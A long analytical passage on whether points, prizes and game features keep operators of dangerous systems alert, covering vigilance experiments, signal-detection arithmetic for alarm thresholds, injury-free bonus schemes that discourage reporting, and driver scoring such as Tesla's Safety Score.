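Mollick told Business Insider that compulsory fun fails because requiring an activity "violates the idea of funness". The Dutch historian Johan Huizinga made a similar point in *Homo Ludens* (1938), a study of play in human culture. He described play as a voluntary activity that people set apart from ordinary life, with its own rules, time and place, and from which they gain no material profit. A chess player who loses a queen, for example, loses nothing outside the game.

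Play depends on suspending the ordinary consequences of what people do, which frees them to experiment, take risks and enjoy losing. This suggests an argument against gamifying dangerous work, where an operator's mistakes keep their ordinary consequences whatever the screen looks like. A game would either fail to feel like play or, worse, succeed and make the danger feel less real.

Professional sport is an obvious objection. Footballers play for their livelihoods, and racing drivers sometimes die. Huizinga thought that professionals had lost the true spirit of play, but this defends the theory only by excluding many people who seem to be playing. He also counted duels and tournaments as play, although people died in them. People can evidently play even when the consequences are serious, so the argument is too strong as it stands.

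Sport still differs from plant supervision because the score in a match determines who wins. An operator's points are only a proxy for the condition of the plant, and they can go up while the plant gets worse. The ESP Game kept the gap between points and quality small by making a good label the easiest way to score, and other players could correct bad labels.

Surgical simulation fits Huizinga's account better. Its purpose is serious, but a trainee who cuts a simulated artery can start again, and points may encourage extra practice. If the scoring rewards speed, though, a trainee could learn to hurry and then hurry with a patient. An instructor can look for this habit before the trainee operates on anyone, a safeguard that would be missing if points were awarded during real operations.

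Even dangerous sports usually have someone outside the contest watch for danger. In motor racing, marshals warn drivers of a crash ahead, and they earn no points for a fast lap or an exciting finish. Reactor operators have a job more like the marshals' than the drivers', because they also watch for danger.

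## Do rewards and game features keep people alert?

In laboratory experiments, game elements often make a dull task more pleasant, and rewards can improve performance on average. Very few experiments have found that either one keeps performance from declining over time.

Evidence for one of these outcomes is easily mistaken for evidence of another. For example, an operator might catch 90 percent of faults at the start of a watch and 70 percent at the end. A prize might raise those figures to 95 and 75, which improves the average but leaves the decline unchanged. Another reward might keep the operator at 90 percent throughout. Both rewards would make the plant safer, because a missed fault is equally dangerous early or late in the shift. A quiz might change neither figure but make the watch more enjoyable. That might help the company keep its staff, but the operator would not catch any more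 faults.

### Money, and the threat of losing it

Earning money for good performance is much like scoring points, except that most people care more about money. In 2014, a research group in Boston compared four groups of people. One group got no reward, one could finish sooner by doing well, and two earned money. One of the paid groups also got periodic updates on its winnings. All three rewarded groups did better on average than the unrewarded group, but all four got worse at about the same rate. The updates, which were close to a running score, did not prevent the decline.

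The same group then tested a different kind of reward in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016). Participants watched photographs that faded into one another every 0.8 seconds for ten minutes. They had to press a button for city scenes, which made up 90 percent of the photographs, and hold back for mountains. Everyone started with $18. In one version, they lost 25 cents each time they pressed for a mountain. In the other, they would lose all $18 if they pressed for one particular mountain, which they believed could appear at any time. It actually appeared, marked by a green outline, after the ten minutes that the researchers analysed.

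People's sensitivity (d′) fell by about 0.08 a minute when they faced small losses, which adds up to a substantial decline given that average d′ was around 3. Eighteen people did the small-loss version first and the large-loss version second, and they showed no significant decline in the second. Practice alone cannot explain this, because a group who did the two versions in the opposite order still declined in their second session, which had only small losses.

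However, that group had also declined in their first session, with the full $18 at risk. Esterman and colleagues ran two more experiments, with 18 people in each, to find out why. In one, people declined during an unrewarded first session, then held steady when they faced the large loss. In the other, people faced the large loss twice and did not decline significantly either time. The threat of a large loss worked in all three groups with ten minutes' experience of the task, but in only one of the two groups new to it.

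Esterman and colleagues think small losses become less motivating as the session goes on because there is less left to win or lose, whereas the $18 stays at stake until the end. This fits the opportunity-cost model. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that watching exhausts people, though ten minutes may have been too short to exhaust anyone.

A reactor operator already faces a large loss if he misses a serious fault, but may still get bored. The difference is probably that the participants knew their expensive mountain would appear within minutes, while the operator has good reason to think nothing will happen tonight. A bigger bonus for catching a real fault would do little to change that expectation.

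### Making the task more demanding

If monotony is the problem, a designer could make the task harder instead of paying people to do it. Bodala, Li and colleagues (2016), in *EEG and Eye Tracking Demonstrate Vigilance Enhancement with Challenge Integration*, asked 12 students to watch a simulated factory and press a key whenever an intruder in military uniform appeared. Intruders appeared every 60 to 90 seconds. After the first 15 minutes, simulated rain obscured the scene for three minutes out of every five over the next 20 minutes. The last ten minutes were dry.

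The students took 4.6 seconds on average to respond in the first phase and 3.65 seconds in the rainy one. They also blinked less in the rain, and their brain activity showed less of the slow rhythm that accompanies fatigue. But everyone did the phases in the same order, so the students may have become faster through practice. The slow rhythm returned in the final dry phase, which suggests that the rain did affect alertness, at least by that measure. Bodala and colleagues give no reaction time for the final phase, which could have helped to show whether rain or practice made the students faster. They also don't report how many intruders the students missed. A control experiment, in which people did the task both with and without rain, had only four participants and compared only their eye movements.

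Few managers would want to blur a real security camera, even if the rain did help guards stay alert. Involving operators more in the work itself is more practical. Pop and colleagues (2012) tested this in a simulation of future air traffic control, in which controllers mostly monitor automation instead of directing aircraft. Sixteen undergraduates trained for six weeks and then spent four weeks watching traffic for failures of the technology that keeps aircraft apart. They got worse at detecting failures during the watch in every condition except the more engaging version of the job after extended practice.

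This experiment is the most relevant to safety-critical work, because its participants knew the job well and were looking for failures of automation. But it was small, and it supports engagement in general rather than game elements in particular. As in the Boston experiments, people benefited most reliably once they had practised. Perhaps learning a new task takes so much effort that extra motivation or activity can't help much. A company that tests a game on new recruits for an afternoon could therefore get a misleadingly poor result, although novelty could just as easily make it misleadingly good.

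A simple interruption may also be enough. In another experiment, people did a 45-minute watch twice. In one session, each missed target triggered either a plain alarm or one of two short digit tasks. The researchers expected the digit tasks to work better because they were more engaging, but all three interventions cut misses by about 30 percent. The interventions were possible only because the computer had a record of the targets. In a plant, a computer that could detect a missed fault could just report it. The researchers had in mind a system that would detect inattention from signals such as brain activity before the operator missed anything, which would avoid this problem if it worked.

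### Points, fish and zombies

Most experiments on game elements compare a standard test of attention or memory with a version that adds those elements. Gallen, Schachtner and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of game features on attention in adults*, gave 94 people aged 21 to 71 both forms of an attention test online. In the plain form, participants pressed a key when a white square appeared at the top of the screen and ignored squares at the bottom. In the game, the squares became lures in a fishing competition, with music, moving water and rival anglers. A correct response caught a fish, and a wrong one brought up junk such as driftwood.

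For 46 of the participants, 77 percent of the squares or lures were targets, and the game made no significant difference to their average speed or accuracy. For the other 48, only 22 percent were targets, and they were slower and less accurate in the game. They were slower even though they earned 500 points for the quickest catches and lost only one for a mistake. This is worrying for anyone who wants to gamify monitoring, because a supervisor's job is much more like the version with fewer targets.

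The game's effect also varied between people. Younger participants tended to respond more consistently in the game than in the plain test, while older participants tended to respond less consistently. When targets were common, the game also suited people who had more symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or who responded more strongly to rewards. Using the same game for a whole control room could therefore help some operators and hinder others, particularly older staff.

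Results from memory tests are slightly better. Bernecker and Ninaus (2020), in *No Pain, no Gain?*, had people watch a blue square jump between four positions and report where it had been two steps earlier. The gamified version replaced the squares with zombies in a graveyard, awarded points and streak bonuses, and showed progress as a brain filling up. The experiment had 190 participants and a repeat had 183. In both, accuracy was almost identical in the plain and gamified versions. People's mood declined during the plain task but held up during the game.

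The zombies may also have reduced lapses. People in the first experiment failed to respond about 18 percent of the time on average. The gamified group missed fewer responses in both experiments, but the difference was statistically significant only in the second. Fewer lapses would be useful on a long watch. However, the gap between the groups did not change significantly as the task went on, so the game seems to have made people respond more often throughout instead of slowing a decline.

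*Gamification of an n-back working memory task*, a smaller study by Scharinger, Prislan and colleagues (2023), used a similar test but gave both versions a score and a progress bar, so they differed only in story and artwork. The 20 participants enjoyed the game version more, but it did not change their performance.

Points alone can make people faster for a while. In *Measuring the Reliability of a Gamified Stroop Task*, Wiley (2024) asked people to report the letter colour of mismatched colour words, such as "blue" in green letters, and of easier words. About half of them played for points. They earned 5 points for a correct answer, lost 5 for an error and got a 25-point bonus for beating their fastest time. In the first session, the 34 people playing for points were about 40 milliseconds faster than the 31 who were not. Three weeks later, the difference was no longer significant.

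According to the paper's summary, the points group also made fewer errors in the first session, but the paper's table of averages shows slightly more. On mismatched words, for example, they were right 92.1 percent of the time, compared with 93.1 percent for the others. They may have hurried, since the bonus rewarded speed. But the points group also seems to have had fewer lapses. Of the unusually slow responses that Wiley discarded, only about 39 percent came from the points group in the first session and 33 percent in the second. This advantage lasted after the gain in average speed had faded.

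In *Is gamification a suitable tool for increasing participant engagement with cognitive tests?*, Lumsden (2018) tested the effects of points and themed graphics separately in three online experiments. Points made people feel more engaged and did not harm the test results. Themed graphics made the results worse and did not clearly make the tests more enjoyable. Neither led people to do more of the tests, and money often seemed to be what kept them taking part.

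Ozaslan, Sadraddini and Marti (2026), in *Gamification Box*, asked 118 people to memorise meaningless syllables and rewarded some of them with entertainment, such as short video clips. The rewarded group enjoyed the task more but did not remember significantly more. Ozaslan and colleagues suggest the benefit would come from people keeping up their effort for longer. That is possible, but their experiment didn't test it, and Lumsden's results count against it.

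### Why might a game element help or hurt?

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still describe the cause of the decline in vigilance as an open question, so any explanation of how a game affects that decline is provisional.

The simplest explanation for a gain is that people try harder when they can win something. This fits the improvement in average performance when people could earn money. It also fits an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues (2015), described by Esterman and colleagues, in which people got worse over two hours and then recovered when the researchers offered an incentive. They evidently still had some attention to give. Mackworth's telephone call may have worked the same way.

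Another possibility is arousal, meaning that any stimulation wakes people up. The best evidence is the plain alarm, which offered no prize or puzzle but worked about as well as the digit tasks. The rain may have had a similar effect, though it also made the students work harder to see. If arousal explains the results, a company may not need a game, because a phone call or a short walk might work just as well.

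Game elements can also tell people how well they are doing. Feedback helped in Mackworth's experiments, and Esterman and colleagues cite a 1962 study of rewards and feedback by Sipowicz, Ware and Baker in which people stayed attentive for more than two hours. The updates on winnings in the 2014 experiment did not slow the decline, perhaps because people can tell little from a total about which responses were wrong. More specific feedback is easy to give in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the right answer to every trial, but in a control room often nobody knows that an operator has missed something until it causes trouble.

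But a game element may also take up mental capacity that the task needs. Scharinger and colleagues looked for this extra load in pupil size and brain activity, and found no increase in their main measures. An exploratory analysis found more of one kind of brain activity during the game, but they thought this could reflect greater effort or concentration. With 20 participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect. They also suggest that extra load and extra motivation might cancel out, which would explain why so many games leave performance unchanged, although the same result would occur if the games had neither effect.

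Distraction explains the fishing game better. When most lures are targets, players respond almost constantly and have less time to look at the scenery than when targets are less common. Gallen and colleagues added artwork, a story, competition, feedback and rewards together, so their experiment can't show which of them hurt performance. Judging by Lumsden's results, the artwork is the most likely cause. Plain points seem safer, provided they don't encourage people to rush.

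### How far do the results carry over?

Even the slowest of these tasks presents targets far more often than a power plant presents faults. Participants in the Boston experiments saw a mountain about every eight seconds, and targets in the fishing game, which were meant to be infrequent, appeared about every nine. If faults occurred as often as Bodala's intruders, an operator would deal with at least 320 in an eight-hour shift. Rewards for catching targets can motivate people who see them this often, but may do very little for an operator who goes months without seeing one.

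Most participants were also young, many of them students, and they took part for less than an hour at a time. Pop and colleagues' ten-week study is an exception, and Wiley at least tested people again after three weeks. The main task in the Boston experiments was also unlike monitoring, because people pressed a button almost constantly and had to stop themselves at certain moments, whereas an operator more often has to act after hours of doing nothing.

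Unlike the laboratory experiments, *Vigilance Impossible*, a study of airline pilots in the cockpit, found that monitoring did not get worse over a long watch. The pilots missed things after other tasks interrupted them, and their minds wandered a great deal when nothing did. They tried to daydream when it would do little harm, but if no such moment came, they daydreamed anyway and missed things. A game could reduce the daydreaming but also add to the interruptions, and we can't tell from the experiments on students which effect would be larger.

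In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber (2019) describes a 2005 experiment by Gunn and colleagues in which people got worse at detecting threat warnings during a simulated military mission of about half an hour. Hemmerich and colleagues note in their review that such declines may be clearer in group averages than in individuals. A supervisor would therefore struggle to tell whether a game had helped a particular operator.

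The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which developed a simulated air traffic task, also counts diagnosis and decision-making as part of real monitoring. None of the experiments with points or zombies tested whether a game improves diagnosis or decision-making, and a bonus for speed could make them worse.

Because there are so few real faults to score, an employer might instead award points for answering regular prompts. Railways have long used such prompts, without points, to check that train drivers are awake. But according to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), drivers can learn to answer them so automatically that they keep responding correctly when no longer fully alert.

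A trial on real operators would be more conclusive than another experiment on students, but it would need a lot of faults. Suppose a game cut the share of faults that operators missed from 30 percent to 20 percent, which would be an excellent result. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 290 faults with the game and another 290 without it. No plant has that many serious faults, so they would have to come from a simulator or from fictional hazards shown on operators' real screens.

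## How can a score change when an operator raises the alarm?

A score can make an operator more or less willing to report faults, whether or not it makes him more alert. Signal detection theory predicts the change from the points on offer, how often faults occur and how well the operator can recognise them. Under some schemes that award points for every fault found, an operator trying to score well would still miss most faults.

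### The best threshold

Each time an operator checks a gauge, the result is a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct "normal". Once each outcome has a value or a cost, one threshold gives the best average result:

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of a correct "normal" + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

Here p is the share of cases that are real faults, so (1 − p) / p is the number of normal cases per fault. The top of the second fraction is how much better it is to be right than wrong when there is no fault. The bottom is the same difference when there is a fault. Costs go in as positive numbers.

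The answer, β (beta), is how strong the evidence should be before the operator reports a fault. At β = 500, what he sees should be at least 500 times as likely with a fault as without one. Madhavan, Lacson and colleagues used this formula to set the points in a luggage-screening experiment (*The Role of Incentive Framing on Training and Transfer of Learning*, 2012). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the formula to people who check AI-assisted work for errors.

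To turn β into rates of hits and false alarms, we need a picture of the evidence. Suppose each case gives the operator a single number, such as how far a needle has moved. In normal cases the numbers follow a bell curve, and in faulty cases they follow an identical curve whose centre is d′ standard deviations higher. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the relation that locates the threshold, which lies ln β / d′ standard deviations above the midpoint between the two curves. The operator reports everything above that point, so

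hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − ln β / d′)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − ln β / d′)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

### A worked example

Suppose that one check in 1,000 involves a real fault and that the operator has a very good d′ of 3. Suppose also that a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm and that correct answers count zero. Then β = 999 × 1/10,000, or about 0.1. The best threshold is 0.77 standard deviations below the midpoint, where the operator catches about 99 percent of faults and raises a false alarm in about 23 percent of normal cases. This high false alarm rate is justified because a report is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above one in 10,000.

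Now suppose the company awards 10 points for a hit, takes away 5 for a false alarm and ignores misses. For an operator who wants points, β = 999 × 5/10, or about 500. The best threshold moves to 2.07 standard deviations above the midpoint, hits fall to about 28 percent and false alarms fall to 0.02 percent. Because he loses no points for a miss, reporting gains him points on average only if the chance of a fault is above one in three.

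A million checks would include 1,000 real faults. The first threshold catches about 988 of them and produces about 232,000 false alarms. The second catches 284 and produces about 180 false alarms. If we count each false alarm as one unit of loss, moving from the first threshold to the second raises the total loss from about 350,000 units to 7.2 million. The operator's manager might still be pleased, because about 60 percent of the operator's reports would now be correct, compared with fewer than one in 200 before.

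Deducting points for misses could correct the score, but only for misses the company finds out about. To match the real costs, a hit would also have to score 50,000 points more than a miss if a false alarm loses 5 points.

Planted threats avoid the second problem, because the company knows where it put them. Suppose they look real, earn the same points as real faults, and are common enough that one case in 50 is a target. Then β = 49 × 5/10 = 24.5, and the hit rate rises to about 67 percent, for real faults as well as planted threats, since the operator can't tell them apart. The false alarm rate also rises, to about 0.5 percent. The gap in points needed to match the real costs shrinks from 50,000 to about 2,450.

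The operator's sensitivity has been 3 throughout, so only his threshold has changed. Similarly, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023) found in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* that rewards changed people's decisions without changing what they experienced seeing. The benefit also depends on the planted threats looking real. If they looked recognizably fake, the operator could readily report them and keep his old threshold for everything else. Airports have used planted threats with working screeners, and the results are a better test than this arithmetic.

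### Do people move their thresholds this way?

People move their thresholds in the predicted direction, and the evidence is strongest for rarity. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets that were either rare or present about half the time. Rarity raised the threshold by 1.8 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14) and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the estimate, but only extreme bias could explain all of it.

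The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people probably learn to expect nothing next time. They would learn the same thing from a live score that goes up each time they correctly report "normal".

People respond less to points than to how rare an event is. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*. In their online experiment, 319 people judged which of two squares contained more dots. On some trials, a message said that one side was three times as likely to be correct. On others, a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. Both changes call for the same threshold, because each multiplies β by three. Going by the medians, people moved about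 three quarters of the way to the best threshold when the likelihood changed, but only about a third of the way when the points changed.

The three-quarters figure makes the result look better than it was, because the favoured side was correct only 66 percent of the time, about twice as often as the other. Participants got no feedback after each trial, so they had little chance to discover this or learn from their mistakes. But researchers have long known that people fail to adjust fully. Meyer and Kuchar call this "sluggish beta" and cite examples from factory inspection, dental X-rays and military target detection.

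It matters a great deal in the worked example, where rarity raises the best threshold and the cost of a miss lowers it. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* explains that these two effects add together, so we can estimate what would happen if an operator made three quarters of the best shift for rarity and one third of the best shift for costs or points.

| What the operator responds to | Best threshold: hits | Best threshold: false alarms | Partial adjustment: hits | Partial adjustment: false alarms |
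|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real costs | 99% | 23% | 79% | 1.4% |
| Score that ignores misses | 28% | 0.02% | 44% | 0.08% |
| Same score with planted threats | 67% | 0.5% | 73% | 0.8% |

This is a rough guide because it extrapolates from results for a factor of three to factors of thousands. If it is roughly right, the bad score does less damage than the formula predicts. But an operator who responds to the real costs also does worse than he should, because the size of those costs does not fully offset his expectation that nothing is wrong. Planted threats still help, and the result with them is close to the result for real costs. Changing how often targets appear may therefore move a threshold more dependably than changing the points.

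Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) found in *Homo economicus in visual search* that when they raised the reward for finding a rare target, people again detected it as well as a common one. They argue that earlier studies made people look irrational by assuming that twice the points feels twice as valuable. Once they allowed for how people perceived the rewards, people's choices were close to the best possible. A company could then use points to get the threshold it wanted for raising the alarm, but only after finding out how much its operators value the points.

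Later results are less encouraging. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* by Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), people looked for three possible targets under a time limit. Awarding more points for the rarer ones reduced misses but did not remove the effect of rarity. The points only earned entries in a £25 lottery, so larger rewards might have had a larger effect. The paper also cites two other studies that contradict Navalpakkam and colleagues' result.

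Weak evidence makes the shortfall worse. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* found that people with and without autism were further from the best threshold when the image was fainter. This is partly mathematical, because dividing ln β by a smaller d′ gives a larger number, so the threshold has further to move. If d′ were 1.5 instead of 3 and no threats were planted, an operator who perfectly followed the score would catch about three real faults in 10,000, which in practice means he would stop reporting.

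### Rewarding hits or punishing misses

The formula adds the points gained for a hit to the points lost for a miss, so the split between them doesn't affect the best threshold. Madhavan and colleagues tested whether this holds for people. They divided 75 participants into five groups and had them look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. One bag in five contained a weapon. One group gained 350 points for a hit and lost 50 for a miss, while another gained 50 and lost 350. Both lost 24 points for a false alarm and gained 1 for correctly passing a bag. The best threshold for both groups is therefore β = 4 × 25/400 = 0.25.

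*The Impact of Performance Incentives During Training on Transfer of Learning* (Brennan, Madhavan and colleagues, 2009), an earlier report on this work, gives figures for the second day, when the weapons were new and the screen no longer showed a score. People who had been rewarded for hits found 61 percent of the weapons but raised false alarms on 60 percent of the harmless bags, so they were practically guessing. People who had lost points for misses found 56 percent of the weapons, which was not significantly lower, and raised false alarms on only 27 percent of the harmless bags.

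A company that wants fewer misses might therefore do better to deduct points for them than to offer a prize for hits. I would not put much weight on this, because the groups were small and the participants were students and local residents. Both groups also seem to have been too reluctant to report weapons. At a β of 0.25, reporting any bag with more than about a 6 percent chance of containing a weapon raises the expected score, yet the group that lost points for misses reported only about a third of all bags. The formula sets this threshold somewhat too low, though, because participants had to click on the weapon itself and a blind guess would usually have missed it.

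### What the model leaves out

Using the model requires an estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and often nobody can supply one. In the worked example, the best operator raises false alarms in 7 percent of normal cases if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and in 79 percent if it is a million times as bad. Reasonable people could disagree by that much about a reactor accident. The harm from a false alarm also depends on how frequent they are, since a crew that hears one every few minutes will probably stop responding to them.

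Meyer and Kuchar also assume that the operator and the whole system have the same payoffs. A score can break this assumption by giving the operator a reason to want something other than a safe plant. How far it does so depends on professional duty, which the formula omits. A conscientious operator may ignore the points and report anything that worries him, in which case the scheme doesn't change his threshold. The record of real incentive schemes is a better guide than the formula to how often people ignore the points.

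Some experimental evidence suggests that a sense of importance matters even without points. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) asked untrained volunteers to look for cancers in mammograms, 4 percent of which contained one. Volunteers who read a passage stressing the medical importance of the task missed fewer cancers than those who read a neutral one, with no detectable rise in false alarms. In another experiment, the researchers falsely told people that they were missing about 40 percent of cancers, when most people missed 20 percent. They then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity did not change. The model describes this kind of shift in threshold, but here it happened without the offer of a reward.

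Leaving out effort is a more serious problem, because the model treats sensitivity as fixed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which describes the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, notes that poor motivation can make people worse at detecting the relevant cues. In one of Kunar and colleagues' experiments, people who signed a pledge to do their best became more sensitive when searching for a letter, though the pledge made no difference with mammograms. Points could have a similar benefit if they made an operator look more carefully, but they could also lower sensitivity. During training in the luggage experiment, average d′ was 1.53 for the group with no points, 1.14 for the group that lost points for misses and 0.75 for the group rewarded for hits. Madhavan and colleagues did not analyse these differences in depth, so they may be due to chance.

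Fatigue also breaks the assumption of a single, steady threshold, and an operator who isn't looking applies no threshold. If the operator in the worked example responded perfectly to the real costs but wasn't paying attention during a fifth of his checks, he would catch about 79 percent of faults instead of 99 percent.

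## What have points and rankings done in dangerous work?

Points and prizes clearly change what people do in dangerous work, but there is much less evidence that they prevent accidents. Some schemes give people a reason to hide accidents, which makes the results look better than they are.

### Prizes for a month without injuries

Many factories reward workers for going a month or a year without an injury. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office estimated from a survey that 22 percent of US manufacturers had "rate-based" schemes in 2010, which reward low numbers of reported injuries or illnesses. About 14 percent had "behavior-based" schemes, which reward actions such as pointing out a hazard.

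In safety bingo, the most game-like version, each worker usually gets a bingo card, the employer draws a number for every day without a reported injury, and the game restarts when somebody reports one. Seven workers at a hotel in Irvine, California, complained to the state regulator about a "Safety Bingo" scheme with a grand prize of up to $25,000 or a new car, saying it discouraged people from reporting injuries, according to Capital & Main's *Is "Safety Bingo" More Like Safety Russian Roulette?* The workers were also campaigning for a union at the time, so they had other reasons to criticise their employer, but their objection is serious.

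Suppose 20 people get hurt at a factory each year and 16 of them report it. The factory introduces a prize, and the next year it receives only eight reports. The injury log would look the same whether ten people got hurt and reported their injuries at the same rate as before, or 20 got hurt again and 12 kept quiet.

Group prizes add peer pressure to hide injuries. If each member of a crew of 20 gets $100 for an injury-free year, reporting one injury costs the injured worker $100 and the other 19 a total of $1,900. The others then have good reason to suggest that a sprained wrist isn't worth mentioning. Several of the experts GAO interviewed warned of this peer pressure and thought workers were most likely to hide minor injuries when the rewards were large.

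Managers may not want to hear about injuries, because some companies ask manufacturers for their injury rates before signing a contract. GAO estimated that 38 percent of the manufacturers that got such requests had schemes rewarding workers for low injury rates, compared with 13 percent of those that did not.

There is little direct evidence that incentive schemes lead workers to hide injuries. GAO found 26 studies of workplace safety published between 2001 and 2011, and only two tested whether incentive schemes affected reporting. Neither found an effect, but both relied on workers' impressions of how much people reported. Only one looked at rate-based schemes, and it surveyed nurses in two states. Researchers rarely have access to workers' medical records, so they can't easily identify workers who got hurt and didn't report it.

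Hinze (2002), which GAO also reviewed, found that behavior-based schemes reduced injury rates and rate-based schemes had no effect. This is weak evidence against widespread hiding of injuries, which should have made the rate-based schemes look successful. But a study of a large retail chain found evidence that drug tests after accidents discouraged people from reporting minor injuries. People seem to hide injuries when reporting them has unwelcome consequences, and losing a prize is one. I think prizes probably cause some underreporting, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

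Even an accurate count of injuries may be a poor guide to the worst dangers. Most workplace injuries are things like cuts and strains, and a refinery can have very few of those while a faulty unit gets closer to exploding. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had tied bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers there feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. These facts don't show that the bonuses caused the fear or the explosion.

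### Paying for precautions

An employer can avoid part of this problem by rewarding precautions that other people can see. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists examples that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has recommended, including T-shirts for safety committee members, modest rewards for safety suggestions, and a party when everyone finishes safety training.

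In the threshold model, an injury-free prize discourages reporting, while a reward for pointing out hazards encourages it. The hazard reward is also easier to verify. A worker can earn an injury-free prize by saying nothing, which leaves a supervisor nothing to check. To earn a reward for spotting a broken handrail, he has to tell somebody where it is, so a supervisor can go and look.

Workers can still fake or pad precautions. They might report minor hazards such as loose carpet tiles all month to collect gift cards. Bainbridge pointed out that operators can write down readings without taking them in, and the same can happen with any checklist. Padding wastes a supervisor's time, but that is usually less harmful than an unreported injury.

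US rules now allow employers to reward workers for reporting hazards and for avoiding injuries. In 2016 OSHA banned employers from retaliating against workers who report injuries, and its early guidance was critical of prizes for staying injury-free. *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (Stille, 2018) was more favourable to them. The memo always allows rewards for reporting hazards or near misses. It also allows an employer to withhold a prize because somebody reported an injury, provided the employer has taken adequate precautions to ensure that workers feel free to report.

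Stille adds that telling workers they are free to report may not be enough when the reward is large. An employer could balance the prize with a reward for identifying unsafe conditions, training on the right to report, and a way to measure how willing workers are to speak up. This condition is sensible, but it may be hard for an inspector to enforce. A critic writing for ISHN, a safety trade magazine, argued that the memo weakened inspectors' ability to enforce the rule without changing its wording.

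The 2018 position still seems to hold. OSHA lists the memo as its only letter of interpretation on this part of the rule. The law firm Orr & Reno (2026) summarised the 30 proposals in the July 2026 regulatory agenda, and none of them concerns incentive schemes.

OSHA has been stricter with companies that want its official recognition as exemplary employers. Under an earlier policy for that programme, OSHA considered that even a pizza party for an injury-free period might discourage workers from reporting injuries. The current *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026) requires companies to show continual improvement on at least four of eight "leading indicators". These track preventive work, such as the number of hazards and near misses reported and the time taken to respond to them. Taking part in an incentive scheme does not by itself count as worker participation.

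Leading indicators can be ambiguous too. If reports of near misses double, workers may have become more willing to report them, or the plant may have become more dangerous. But at least someone has the reports and can investigate them.

### Scoring drivers

Driving is easier to score than most dangerous work because a phone or a car can record every trip. Choudhary, Shunko and colleagues (2019), in *Nudging Drivers to Safety*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,069 users of a smartphone app in India. The app used the phone's sensors to score each trip on behaviour such as braking, acceleration and speeding. Three groups of drivers then got messages comparing their latest score with an earlier result and encouraging them to beat it. One group was compared with their personal best, another with their personal average and the third with their previous trip. A fourth group got no such message.

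Messages comparing drivers with their personal best or with their personal average each improved scores by a little under 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trip in those groups would beat about 57 percent of trips in the group without messages. Both messages also made driving more consistent. Choudhary and colleagues report no such effect from comparisons with the previous trip. Worse drivers benefited more than better ones.

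This is probably the best evidence for scoring people who do something dangerous. The experiment was randomised, which matters because insurers' schemes usually monitor only drivers who opt in, as AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, points out. The messages also cost almost nothing and didn't set drivers against one another.

However, the drivers improved on the same score they were told to beat in the messages. Choudhary and colleagues say the gain would add nearly 1.8 years to the average time between accidents, but the company that launched the app estimated this figure from the change in scores. The researchers also cite their own earlier finding that simple feedback on driving made people drive worse on average, so a designer can't assume that a score will help.

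A bus safety scheme in Kenya used no scores. Habyarimana and Jack (2015) found that accident rates fell when buses carried stickers encouraging passengers to complain about dangerous driving. Unlike a phone's sensors, passengers can judge whether a driver had a good reason to brake.

Tesla introduced its Safety Score in 2021 and used it to decide which owners could try a test version of its driver-assistance software. The original score penalised hard braking, among other things. One critic, in Jalopnik's *Tesla Is Now Ranking Drivers With A 'Safety Score'*, objected that hard braking is the right response if a child runs into the road. Teslarati reported that an owner lost points for stopping at a quick yellow light. InsideEVs described a test drive in which the driver lost points for braking, turning and following but none for speeding or ignoring red lights.

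Some owners adapted their driving to the score. One wrote in CleanTechnica's *How to Get a Tesla Safety Score of 100* (2021) that he slowed down well before green lights in case they changed, then sped up once it would be difficult to stop without using the brake pedal. He thought this was legal and safe, and slowing early may well have been an improvement. His colleague's CleanTechnica article, *I’d Bet Tesla’s “Safety Score” Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021), defended the scheme but included a second-hand report of someone who ran a stop sign to avoid braking. These are anecdotes, and neither the critics nor the defenders had figures on crashes.

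In version 2.0 of the score, Tesla then added penalties for excessive speeding and unbuckled seat belts and stopped counting hard braking at yellow lights, InsideEVs reported. The yellow-light exemption applies only to cars with newer computers, and only if the car detects the light, according to Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*.

The current formula is in Tesla's *Safety Score*. For a driver whose only faults are hard braking and speeding, it comes to

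predicted collisions per million miles = 0.3278 × 1.2590^H × 1.0398^S

score = 118.83 − 57.44 × predicted collisions

where H is the percentage of braking time spent braking hard and S is the percentage of driving time spent speeding excessively. With no faults, the score is 100. It falls to about 95 if H is 1 and to about 99 if S is 1. Because people spend much less time braking than driving, a second of hard braking costs far more points than a second of speeding.

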